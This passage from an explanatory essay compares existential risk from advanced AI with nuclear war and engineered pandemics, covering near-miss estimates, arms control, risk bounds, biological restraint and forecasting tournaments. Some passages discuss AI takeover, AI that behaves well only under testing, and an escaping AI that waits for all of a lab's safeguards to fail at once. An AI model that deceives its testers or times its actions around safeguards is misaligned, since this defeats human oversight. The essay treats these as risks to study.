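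Reisner and colleagues studied only a regional war, so their result does not rule out a nuclear winter after a war between the United States and Russia. Even if the estimate of 150 Tg of soot for that war were five times too high, the remaining 30 Tg would be enough in Xia's model to starve well over a billion people.

### Why extinction is unlikely

Many people would survive even the worst scenario in the table. Xia and colleagues used the 2010 population of the countries they studied, 6.7 billion, and about 1.4 billion of those people would still have food after two years. Australia would do better than most countries because its wheat would keep growing, and New Zealand would also suffer less, though both might receive many refugees. A RAND team that studied how humanity might be wiped out reached a similar conclusion about the world's whole nuclear arsenal.

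Most researchers think nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction. The existential risk comes mainly from the chance that survivors would never recover. They would still have libraries, tools and farmland, and many would live in countries that had not been bombed. But they would face broken trade, damaged institutions and perhaps further wars, and would struggle to deal with a pandemic or a dangerous technology.

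After a nuclear war, nothing except perhaps other people would be working to stop the survivors from rebuilding, but a superintelligence that had taken over would have reasons to keep control. So even if nuclear war is more likely than an AI takeover in any given year, it may contribute less existential risk.

### The present nuclear danger

The world had about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, down from over 70,000 in the 1980s, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the annual summary from SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. About 9,745 were available for military use. Countries had deployed 4,012 of these on missiles and aircraft, and kept between 2,100 and 2,200 on high alert. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that the number available for use had risen by roughly 130 in a year. China has about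 620 warheads and is adding to its arsenal faster than any other country.

No treaty now limits the two largest nuclear arsenals. New START, which capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired on 5 February 2026. Two days later, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. A source told Kommersant that there was no dialogue when the six months ended (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). According to the newspaper, Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China.

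In November the leaders of all three countries met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has consistently refused three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two.

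The best-known measure of this danger is the Doomsday Clock, which shows how close a board of specialists thinks humanity is to destroying itself. The board sets the clock each year after consulting a group that includes eight Nobel laureates. In January 2026 it moved the clock to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight*, 2026).

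The clock expresses its keepers' overall judgement about nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats, AI and the quality of political leadership. It gives no probability, and 85 seconds to midnight can't be converted into a hazard rate. It also changes too rarely to reflect a crisis. For example, it stood at seven minutes to midnight before, during and after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and its keepers moved it back to twelve minutes the next year. The clock is useful as a warning from informed people that conditions are getting worse, but it can't show how much worse, or how nuclear risk compares with risk from AI.

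### Estimating a yearly rate from near misses

No two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war, so researchers estimate the likelihood of one partly from occasions when one almost started. Two of the best-documented occasions were during the Cold War.

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo and had lost contact with Moscow. By some accounts, its captain thought war had started and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, and Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, talked him out of it.

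On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that five missiles were coming from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve far more than five, and ground radar showed nothing. He reported the warning as a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered it.

If there have been *n* near misses in *T* years, and each had a chance *p* of leading to nuclear war, the hazard rate is

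*h* = (*n*/*T*) × *p*

The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in 1949, so there have been two nuclear-armed rivals for 77 years. If we count only these two incidents, *n*/*T* is 2/77, or about 2.6% a year. The result depends on *p*, which nobody can observe.

| Chance that each near miss would lead to war | Hazard rate, per year | Chance of war over a century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.026% | 2.6% |
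| 1 in 10 | 0.26% | 23% |
| 1 in 3 | 0.87% | 58% |

All three values of *p* are defensible. Crew members of B-59 disagree about how close the captain came to firing. Petrov did not control any missiles, and his superiors might also have waited for radar confirmation. But other incidents may still be secret. Historians have also listed many less serious alarms, and including them would raise *n* while lowering the average *p*.

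These rates cover nuclear war of any size, including the use of a single nuclear torpedo with no further strikes. The existential risk is each rate multiplied by the chance that such a war would escalate and civilisation would never recover. If that chance were 1 in 100, the middle row would give an existential risk of 0.0026% a year.

The method is crude, but there is no equivalent for AGI. The security incidents at AI companies in 2026 were failures of control, but none came close to causing a catastrophe. They show which safeguards failed, but not how often such failures would be fatal if the systems were far more capable.

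### How the technologies differ

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who can build it | Ten states have done so, including South Africa, which later dismantled its weapons | A small number of companies lead, most of them American or Chinese |
| Scarce materials | Every bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium | Training needs huge numbers of advanced chips, but copying a trained model costs almost nothing |
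| Visibility to inspectors | Reactors, enrichment plants, missile silos and tests leave physical traces | Data centres are visible, but the work their computers are doing is not |
| Commercial value | The weapons have none | The same model may be a profitable product and a danger |
| Deterrence | Fear of retaliation discourages deliberate attacks | Retaliation cannot discourage an accident |
| Acting by itself | A warhead cannot choose targets or resist dismantling | An AI agent can make and carry out plans |

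Of these differences, commercial value is probably the main reason AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons. Governments could restrict bomb-making with little harm to the rest of the economy, and inspectors can visit the few hundred sites where nuclear energy has civilian uses. Limiting AI models would take useful tools from customers and revenue from some of the world's largest companies, which would probably oppose it.

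Although AI models are easy to copy, the scarcity of advanced chips could help governments control who trains them. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, so governments could monitor the supply somewhat as they monitor uranium. But this control works only before and during training. Someone who steals a finished model needs far fewer chips to run it than were needed to train it, whereas someone who steals a bomb design still has to obtain plutonium.

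Deterrence works differently for AI because nobody would lose control of a system on purpose. Nuclear deterrence relies on leaders who want to survive and who can see that attacking would get them killed. A company that trains a dangerous model by mistake has not decided to attack anyone, and an AI system that had escaped might have nothing that a government could threaten. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that countries deter the race to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any rival's project that came close to it, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by attacking data centres. That could restrain governments, but they would need to know how far along a rival was, and a mistaken attack on a data centre could start a war between nuclear powers.

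The last row of the table is the most important for existential risk. People can make terrible decisions about nuclear weapons, but the weapons don't stop them from making better decisions later. There are partial exceptions, such as the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which could help launch a retaliatory strike if an attack had killed the country's leaders. But even Perimeter could not change its own purpose or make more missiles.

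AI compares favourably with nuclear weapons in some ways. Nuclear weapons are built to destroy cities and can do so, whereas AI developers are trying to make their systems helpful and can test and correct each model before building the next. Nuclear weapons also remain dangerous for as long as they exist, while much of the risk from AGI might pass once people have created superintelligence safely.

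### How quickly governments controlled the bomb

The United States tested the first nuclear weapon on 16 July 1945. In 1946 it proposed putting dangerous nuclear work under an international authority, but the Soviet Union would not accept the terms and tested its own bomb three years later. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. Most countries promised under the treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the five that already had them promised to work towards disarmament.

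The first limit on nuclear testing came 18 years after the first atomic bomb, and the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons came five years later. The Cuban missile crisis happened before either was agreed, and the number of warheads kept rising until the 1980s. If AI governance took as long, counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the equivalent of the test ban would arrive in 2040. Leaders of AI companies expect AGI more than a decade before that.

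The treaties were slow, but they helped. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975. Nine countries have them today. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty is under strain. In May 2026 a conference to review it ended without a joint statement for the third time in a row, and SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, called this a blow to the treaty's central bargain.

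The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground tests because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections. Each country could detect the other's atmospheric tests from home because radioactive dust crosses borders, but small underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes. AI training is more like an underground test, because other governments may notice a large data centre but cannot tell, without inspectors or special hardware, whether it is training a dangerous model or serving ordinary customers.

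Governments are already discussing AI audits and incident reports before AGI exists, whereas nuclear diplomacy began after two cities had been destroyed. This early start is an advantage, but Hiroshima also ended any argument over whether the bomb was dangerous. Legislators deciding about AGI have to rely on forecasts, experiments and minor incidents, and specialists still disagree about what these mean.

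### Calculating the risk in advance

Before the first nuclear test, physicists considered whether it might destroy the world. In 1942 Edward Teller, who later helped design the hydrogen bomb, suggested that a nuclear explosion might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. The fusion would release more heat, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

Physicists on the bomb project worked on the problem during the war, and Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a report dated 1946, a year after the test. Their reasoning had three steps:

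1. The reaction can spread only if hot air produces energy from fusion faster than it loses energy by radiation.
2. Where the reaction rates were unknown, they assumed values that made ignition more likely.
3. Even then, the losses were greater than the gains at every temperature they considered.

They concluded that ignition was very unlikely, but called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis.

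They were right, but a later mistake shows how such an argument could fail. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. If the earlier group had similarly overlooked a reaction in the air, their careful comparison of gains and losses would have been worthless.

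A similar question arose in 1999 about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State. Some people feared it might create "strangelets", a hypothetical form of matter that could convert the Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have been causing comparable collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. Different groups used this record to calculate upper bounds on the chance of catastrophe, ranging from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 million.

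In 2004 the physicist Adrian Kent argued that these bounds were far from reassuring. With six billion people alive, a 1-in-50-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 120 expected deaths, and a 1-in-100,000 chance to 60,000. Nobody would approve an ordinary experiment that they expected to kill 120 people. Kent calculated that to match existing policy on radiation, the risk would have to be below about 1 in 10^15 a year, even ignoring future generations. He recommended that society agree on an acceptable risk before an experiment, and that people with no stake in the experiment help assess its risk.

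Kent's arithmetic applies to upper bounds, and the physicists thought the true risk was far lower. But as Toby Ord and two colleagues have pointed out, any very small risk estimate is only as reliable as the argument behind it. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that a safety argument contains a serious error, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The possibility of error alone then adds a risk of one in a million, 50 times as large as the 1-in-50-million bound.

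No one has calculated a comparable bound for AGI, because no theory links an AI system's training to the aims it will have, and superintelligence has never arisen in nature. The bomb physicists knew which process would cause the catastrophe and which physical laws governed it, so they could compare two quantities and see which was larger. The collider physicists could point to billions of years of natural collisions.

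Testing cannot fill the gap. If a system passes all of *n* independent tests, statisticians can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To reach the collider bound that Kent found inadequate, a developer would need 150 million tests without a failure. The result would hold only for situations like those in the tests, and only if the system behaved the same way when it detected that it was not being tested, which physicists can take for granted when they study air molecules.

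In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark and colleagues measured how well weaker AI models could supervise stronger ones in four games, including a debate and a hunt for hidden flaws in code. They used the results to estimate how often such supervision would succeed with a particular gap in skill. The highest estimate was about 52%, which implies a failure rate of at least about 48%, far above one in a million. The games are much simpler than supervising a real superintelligence, so these figures don't put a bound on the risk, but this is the kind of calculation that Kent wanted people to do in advance.

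No calculation bounds the risk from AGI, so the people deciding whether to build it have to rely on judgement, whereas those deciding about the bomb and the collider had a calculation. The lack of a bound does not show that the risk is high. Nobody has proved that the risk is negligible or that catastrophe is nearly certain.

### How AI could change nuclear risk

The two risks are also connected, because AI could make nuclear war more likely. It could shorten the time leaders have to decide whether to launch. A missile can fly between Russia and the United States in about half an hour, which leaves a president only minutes to respond to a warning. If one side used AI to plan and fight faster, the other might feel it had to do the same. AI might also help a country find the submarines and mobile launchers that its rivals rely on for retaliation. A government that feared losing its weapons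 in a first strike would have more reason to use them early in a crisis.

AI could also have benefits. Better analysis of satellite and radar data might have shown that the 1983 alarm was false, and AI could help inspectors monitor a treaty. According to The News, a Pakistani newspaper, AI is currently believed to have only supporting roles in nuclear command, such as maintenance and monitoring, and no part in launch or targeting decisions. Governments keep these systems secret, so outsiders cannot be sure.

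The United States and China have begun to discuss limits on AI. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly messages travelled between them.

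Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, then reported a broader understanding between Presidents Trump and Xi, which would cover conventional weapons as well as nuclear ones. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

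The understanding between Trump and Xi on military AI is much weaker than a treaty. Neither government has explained how it would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Bessent described its scope in two ways, first as "any military decisions" that AI makes and then as only "major" military actions. The narrower version would let AI make many smaller decisions without people, some of which could start a crisis. Neither country has any obvious way to check whether the other is keeping its promise.

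Much would also depend on what the person could do. Petrov could compare the satellite warning with radar, and he understood the system well enough to doubt it. An officer who had two minutes to approve an AI system's recommendation and no other source of information would satisfy Bessent's wording but might be unable to catch the same mistake.

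## How does the risk from AGI compare with that from engineered pandemics?

An engineered pandemic resembles an escaped AI system more than a nuclear war does, because a warhead explodes once, while a pathogen can keep spreading long after its release without anyone deciding to continue the attack. But researchers can judge the danger of engineered pandemics partly from centuries of natural epidemics, and they have no such record for AGI.

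### What past epidemics did

The 1918 influenza pandemic killed more than 50 million people, between 1% and 5% of the world's population. The same share today would be roughly 80 to 400 million people, which is below the usual 10% threshold for a global catastrophe. The Black Death killed over a quarter of Europe's population in the fourteenth century.

The epidemics that followed European colonisation of the Americas were even worse. Koch and colleagues estimated in 2019 that these epidemics killed about 90% of the Indigenous population. Several diseases struck people who had no immunity and were also suffering war, enslavement and the loss of their land. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) cites losses of 86% among the Massachusett, a people of New England, and 98% among the Western Abenaki. Abenaki communities still exist. A worldwide loss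 of 98% would leave about 160 million survivors.

A natural pandemic is very unlikely to end humanity. It would have to reach remote communities, kill people with rare genetic resistance and resist every treatment. Evolution often selects against such a disease, because a pathogen that kills quickly has less time to spread. Disease has contributed to under 4% of the species extinctions recorded since 1500. Most of these were amphibians, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie mention only one mammal, a rat from Christmas Island.

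### Why engineered pandemics could be worse

Natural selection favours pathogens that spread, whether or not they kill. A weapons designer could aim for harm directly and try to combine dangerous properties that rarely occur together in nature. In an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, the median participant put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.05% for a natural pandemic and 2% for an engineered one.

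States have a long record of developing biological weapons. Millett and Snyder-Beattie count 18 cases of actual or possible use between 1915 and 2000. The Soviet programme lasted until 1992, two decades after the country signed the treaty banning such weapons. But Millett and Snyder-Beattie found no evidence that any state had tried to make a weapon that could end humanity, which would also threaten the country that made it.

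A group that wanted everyone to die would not be deterred by that. Millett and Snyder-Beattie write that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought biological weapons to cause extinction but lacked the ability. They worry that biotechnology could become easier to use before such groups disappear.

### Why the estimates differ so much

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics over the next century at 1 in 30. Millett and Snyder-Beattie consider extinction from biological weapons extremely unlikely, and their calculations from historical data give much lower figures than Ord's.

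| Estimate | Basis | Risk per year | Risk over a century, at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Personal judgement, including future technology | 0.034% | 1 in 30 |
| Oxford survey, 2008 | Median answer from conference participants | 0.022% | 1 in 46 |
| Terrorism | Extrapolation from past attacks | 0.00014% | 1 in 7,000 |
| Biological warfare | Extrapolation from past wars | 0.00005% | 1 in 20,000 |
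| Research on dangerous pathogens | Estimates of accidents and misuse | 0.0000016% to 0.00008% | 1 in 625,000 to 1 in 12,500 |

The terrorism figure shows how these calculations work:

1. In the record of chemical and biological attacks, an attack with ten times as many casualties is about 3.2 times rarer.
2. If that pattern continued far beyond any known attack, about 1 attack in 70,000 would kill more than five billion people.
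3. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume one attack a year, and a 10% chance that a death toll that high would eventually lead to extinction.
4. The result is about 1 in 700,000 a year.

The result depends heavily on the first step. If new technology made an attack with ten times as many casualties only 1.8 times rarer, the same calculation would give Ord's 1 in 30 over a century. We cannot tell from past attacks whether that will happen. Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledge that their historical models leave out the main source of future risk, which is technology that would let many more people build advanced weapons. They also warn that their estimates could be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

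Most of the gap between Ord's estimate and the historical figures comes from different assumptions about future biotechnology. The historical figures are a poor guide to the danger in 2080, though they are reasonable for older technology. Ord tries to include that future danger, and he also counts unrecoverable collapse. However, no data could confirm a figure as specific as his 1 in 30.

### How the two dangers differ

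| Feature | Engineered pandemic | AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Self-spreading harm | Infected people pass the disease on | A system could copy itself to any computers able to run it |
| Falling cost | Biotechnology is becoming cheaper and needs less expertise | Training a leading model is expensive, but running a copy is cheap |
| Small groups | A small team might one day be able to cause a catastrophe | Few companies can build the most advanced systems, though others could steal or misuse them |
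| Accidents | A pathogen could escape from a laboratory | A developer could create a dangerous system while trying to make a useful one |
| Physical limits | A pathogen needs hosts, so isolation can stop it | AI needs chips, electricity and, for now, human maintenance |
| Defences | Vaccines, cleaner indoor air and early detection help against many diseases | Nobody has shown how to control a system far more capable than its overseers |

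The number of groups that could cause a disaster affects how governments can prevent it. Suppose 1,000 groups could each start a catastrophic pandemic, and each had a 1-in-10,000 chance of doing so in a given year. The chance of at least one such pandemic would be about 9.5% a year. Ten AI companies would create about the same risk if each had a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe. Inspectors could watch ten companies far more closely than 1,000 groups, but each company would be 100 times as likely to cause a catastrophe.

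The chance of an accident is easier to estimate in biology than in AI. A detailed assessment cited by Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that American research on potential pandemic pathogens would accidentally cause a global pandemic. The upper figure is 50 times the lower one, but researchers could base the range on known laboratories and their procedures. They have no equivalent basis for estimating the chance of an accident at an AI company.

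We also have better defences against engineered pandemics than against AGI. Cleaner indoor air would reduce ordinary flu as well as the spread of an engineered disease, so it could be worth paying for even if no attack came. But a new vaccine needs trials and factories, and a disease that spread quickly could kill many people before one was ready.

### Would the danger adapt to countermeasures?

Viruses evolve, and later variants of the COVID-19 virus partly escaped the immunity from vaccines. But evolution can only respond to defences that already exist. A virus cannot find out that engineers are building a vaccine factory and sabotage it. It also cannot behave harmlessly in a laboratory so that people will let it out.

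A sufficiently capable AI might do both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the ability to block countermeasures among those that a loss of control would require, and reports early signs of these abilities in AI systems.

Suppose a laboratory has three independent safeguards, each of which fails on one day in ten. All three fail together on about one day in 1,000, so an accident on a random day has a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting past them. An AI system that could observe the safeguards and wait for all three to fail would have about a two-in-three chance of escaping within three years. Adding safeguards would still help, but much less than multiplying their failure rates suggests.

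Human attackers can also plan around safeguards, so a biological attack differs less from the AI case than an accident does. But once released, a pathogen has no strategy of its own, and doctors can test a treatment without worrying that the disease is deliberately misleading them. People eradicated smallpox through years of vaccination and case tracing, but because the virus could not plan against them, that success is weak evidence that people could regain control of a superintelligence.

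The ability to plan could make AI easier to control than a virus in one respect, because it could make AI possible to deter. An AI system that expected people to catch it might not try to escape. Some experts cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* think monitoring will detect dangerous behaviour in time, though a superintelligence might be able to tell when nobody would catch it.

### Two cases of restraint in biology

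Biologists have twice acted to limit their own research before it caused serious harm. In 1974 a group led by the American biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists to suspend some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. About 140 people met at Asilomar, California, the following February and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk. The conference's guidelines influenced the rules of the US National Institutes of Health and the biosafety levels that laboratories use worldwide, according to ORF Middle East, a research organisation.

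The pause lasted less than a year, and the research later gave people with diabetes a new source of insulin. Asilomar therefore shows that scientists can stop briefly to agree on precautions, but not that they would permanently give up useful work.

The second case is mirror bacteria, which do not exist yet. Many molecules in living things could take either of two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life mainly uses one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems and natural predators might fail to stop such an organism. They urged that nobody create one unless compelling new evidence showed it would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

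Some of the people who gave the warning, including the biochemist Kate Adamala, had worked towards mirror life themselves. The group published a 299-page technical report and asked other scientists to look for mistakes. Zadeh reports in *The Doomsday Organism* that by April 2025, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had backed a call for measures to prevent the creation of mirror life.

Scientists still disagree about how dangerous mirror life would be. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), participants disagreed widely about how immune systems would respond and whether mirror cells could survive in the wild. One speaker said significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking. But WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) concludes that catastrophic harm is plausible, that the foreseeable benefits are few and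 that the ability to create mirror life is probably at least a decade away. Given those judgements, waiting for better evidence would sacrifice very little.

The warning has led to many recommendations but few binding rules. UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a precautionary global moratorium, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended starting with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments from scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for government action. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board said international guardrails should be in place well before mirror life becomes possible.

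The clearest government response came in July 2026, 19 months after the warning, when the United States Government (2026) prohibited federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. It defines this broadly as work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in ways that could seriously harm society, and explicitly includes creating mirror organisms. Stopping privately funded work would require a new law, according to the policy. The Chinese news site Huxiu reported in September that no government had yet banned mirror-life research by law.

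### Why restraint has been harder in AI

AI researchers have issued similar warnings with less effect. In March 2023 an open letter asked developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading company paused.

One difference is that public funders paid for much of the early work towards mirror life and can slow it by withdrawing grants, while private investors and customers pay for most advanced AI. WHO points out that chemists could make useful mirror molecules without creating a living mirror organism, so scientists can avoid the danger and keep most of the benefits. AI companies have no such easy substitute, because the abilities that make a system valuable, such as planning and writing software, could also make it dangerous.

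AI development also has no obvious stopping point, because AI improves gradually and people disagree about what would count as AGI. A self-replicating mirror cell would be a distinct new thing, but a ban on creating one would still leave scientists free to develop much of what someone would need to make it. BBC Science Focus reports that some experts worry about combined progress in two useful fields, mirror molecules and artificial cells.

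Restraint is also hard in biology when the research is useful. Huxiu reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 over gain-of-function concerns would remain on hold under the new American policy, and that about half of them concerned tuberculosis. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, thought the policy could be too lax or too strict. Other specialists warned that it could weaken preparations for future outbreaks, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026).

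Advanced AI is more like tuberculosis research than mirror bacteria, because people already benefit from it and would lose those benefits if it stopped. The success of voluntary restraint on mirror life is therefore only modest evidence that AI companies could also restrain themselves. OpenAI's decision to slow its Astra model is more relevant, because the company delayed a product it expected to sell.

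### How AI changes biological risk

AI could help someone cause a pandemic by supplying expertise that experienced biologists have and written instructions lack, such as how to recognise and correct certain mistakes. In one test, OpenAI's 2025 model o3 outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Grey and Segerie report that a group of 46 experts had expected AI to match leading virology teams only after 2030, but later testing found that it already had.

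A novice using an AI that scores well on tests might still be unable to complete a weapon, because they would need equipment and materials and would have to do difficult work by hand. Early experiments found that AI gave people little or no more help than the internet alone, but most had few participants and used models that soon became outdated. A more recent experiment found that AI helped substantially with harmless tasks chosen to resemble parts of weapons development. Laws and treaties prevent researchers from testing the dangerous tasks directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that AI's effect on real-world risk remains very uncertain.

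In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it had released with its AI Safety Level 3 protections. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), additional AI models monitored conversations and blocked a narrow range of harmful information, initially only about biological weapons. Other measures made the model harder to steal. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed these protections, but it could not rule that out because the model performed too well in tests.

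OpenAI made a similar decision that year. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it treated ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 Thinking as having "High capability" in this area and activated the corresponding safeguards, again as a precaution. Both companies acted before they had proof of danger, much as the 38 biologists asked, but they still released the models with the added protections.

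People can remove these safeguards from models whose weights anyone can download. Specialised biological tools are even less protected. One survey found safeguards on only 3% of 375 such tools. Another rated 23% of the highest-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source, or about one in seven of the highest-performing tools.

Government rules also leave gaps. The American policy of July 2026 restricts creating a dangerous agent designed on a computer, but generally permits purely computational research. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy sets up a group to monitor AI in biology but doesn't ban the use of AI in hazardous projects. This limits interference with useful science, but someone could produce a dangerous design before the main restrictions applied.

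AI can also strengthen defences by helping scientists detect outbreaks, find drugs and design vaccines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers this likely to be a key way of reducing biological risk. Anthropic reports that biologists already use Claude to organise data and speed up analysis. But an attacker would need to succeed only once, while a vaccine must pass trials and reach billions of people. AI would help defenders most if governments prepared factories, trials and distribution in advance.

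### Why separate totals can mislead

If someone used AI to create a pathogen that ended humanity, one researcher might count the catastrophe under biology and another under AI. An AI system that had escaped human control might also use a pathogen as a weapon. Adding published estimates for the two causes could therefore count the same event twice.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineered pandemics would pose a 2% risk of existential catastrophe over some period in a world without advanced AI. In a world with advanced AI, better medicine cuts that risk to 1%, but AI also enables pandemics that would not otherwise have happened.

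| Catastrophe | Without advanced AI | With advanced AI | Counted under |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic created without AI's help | 2% | 1% | Biology |
| Pandemic that AI made possible | 0% | 2% | Biology and AI |
| Loss of control without a pandemic | 0% | 3% | AI |
| **Total** | **2%** | **6%** | |

If only one of these catastrophes can happen, the total risk with advanced AI is 6%. The risk from biology is 3% if it includes every pandemic, and the risk from AI is 5% if it includes every AI-related catastrophe. Adding those figures gives 8%, which is too high because it counts AI-enabled pandemics twice.

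The 5% figure would also overstate how much AI had increased the risk. AI raised the total by only four percentage points, from 2% to 6%, because it prevented some pandemics as well as causing others. If its medical benefits were larger or its safeguards better, the increase would be smaller. A government deciding how to regulate AI needs to estimate this change in total risk, which it cannot do by comparing a published figure for AI with one for biology.

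## What probabilities do experts and forecasters give, and how far can they be trusted?

Two published sets of estimates compare the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics on a roughly like-for-like basis. The first, in Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), is one philosopher's judgement. The second comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) collected forecasts from specialists and from superforecasters, people with a measured record of accuracy on short-run questions.

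| Cause | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Domain experts: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: catastrophe by 2100 | Domain experts: catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 3% | 2.13% | 12% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.1% | 0.074% | 0.55% | 4% | 8% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.8% | 3% |
| All causes | 16.7% | 1% | 6% | 9% | 20% |

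The tournament figures are medians. "Extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 people were left alive, and "catastrophe" meant more than 10% of humanity died within five years. Ord's figures cover 20 more years and include unrecoverable collapse, so they should be higher. The wider definition could matter a lot for AI, because a takeover that left most people alive would count under Ord's definition but not the tournament's. Ord warned that each of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low.

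The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely to kill nearly everyone. Dividing their extinction figures by their catastrophe figures suggests they expected roughly 18% of AI catastrophes and 2% of nuclear catastrophes to lead to extinction. That fits the usual view that a nuclear war would leave survivors.

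These estimates are too imprecise to support arguments that depend on the second digit. FRI asked about total extinction risk separately, and the superforecasters gave 1%, but their estimates for the three causes add up to only 0.46%. Other causes explain some of the difference, and medians for separate causes need not add up to the median for the total.

### How the tournament worked

FRI recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, who worked from June to October 2022. Only some of the experts specialised in any one danger. About 30 gave the AI figures in the table, and 13 gave the nuclear ones.

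The participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. Later they joined teams, which discussed the questions and wrote up the best arguments for the team's median forecast, along with arguments for higher and lower figures. The process had four stages, so participants had several chances to revise their forecasts. FRI paid bonuses for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

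It is hard to reward accuracy on a question about 2100. FRI therefore used a method called reciprocal scoring, in which it also asked each participant to predict what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and paid those who came closest. If everyone expects the others to reason carefully, reasoning carefully is a good way to predict their answers. But the method also rewards knowing your colleagues' views, so in a group that shared a mistaken assumption, the person who best predicted the resulting errors would earn the most.

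The best scorers gave much lower estimates. The top fifth of superforecasters had a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, and the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, had a median of 0.24%. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, notes that superforecasters scored better than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while both groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community who have spent years discussing forecasts together, so their scores are weak evidence that the lower figures are right.

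The pathogen figures have the further weakness that forecasters never debated them. FRI's funders feared that open discussion of extinction by disease might give someone harmful ideas, so FRI asked about it only in surveys before and after the tournament. Only seven biology experts answered the later survey, as Williams explains in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* Their median of 1% for engineered pathogens is 100 times the superforecasters' figure, but replacing two of the seven could have changed it a lot.

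### Four months of debate and little agreement

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed the other's views much, despite four months of discussion and payments for persuasion.

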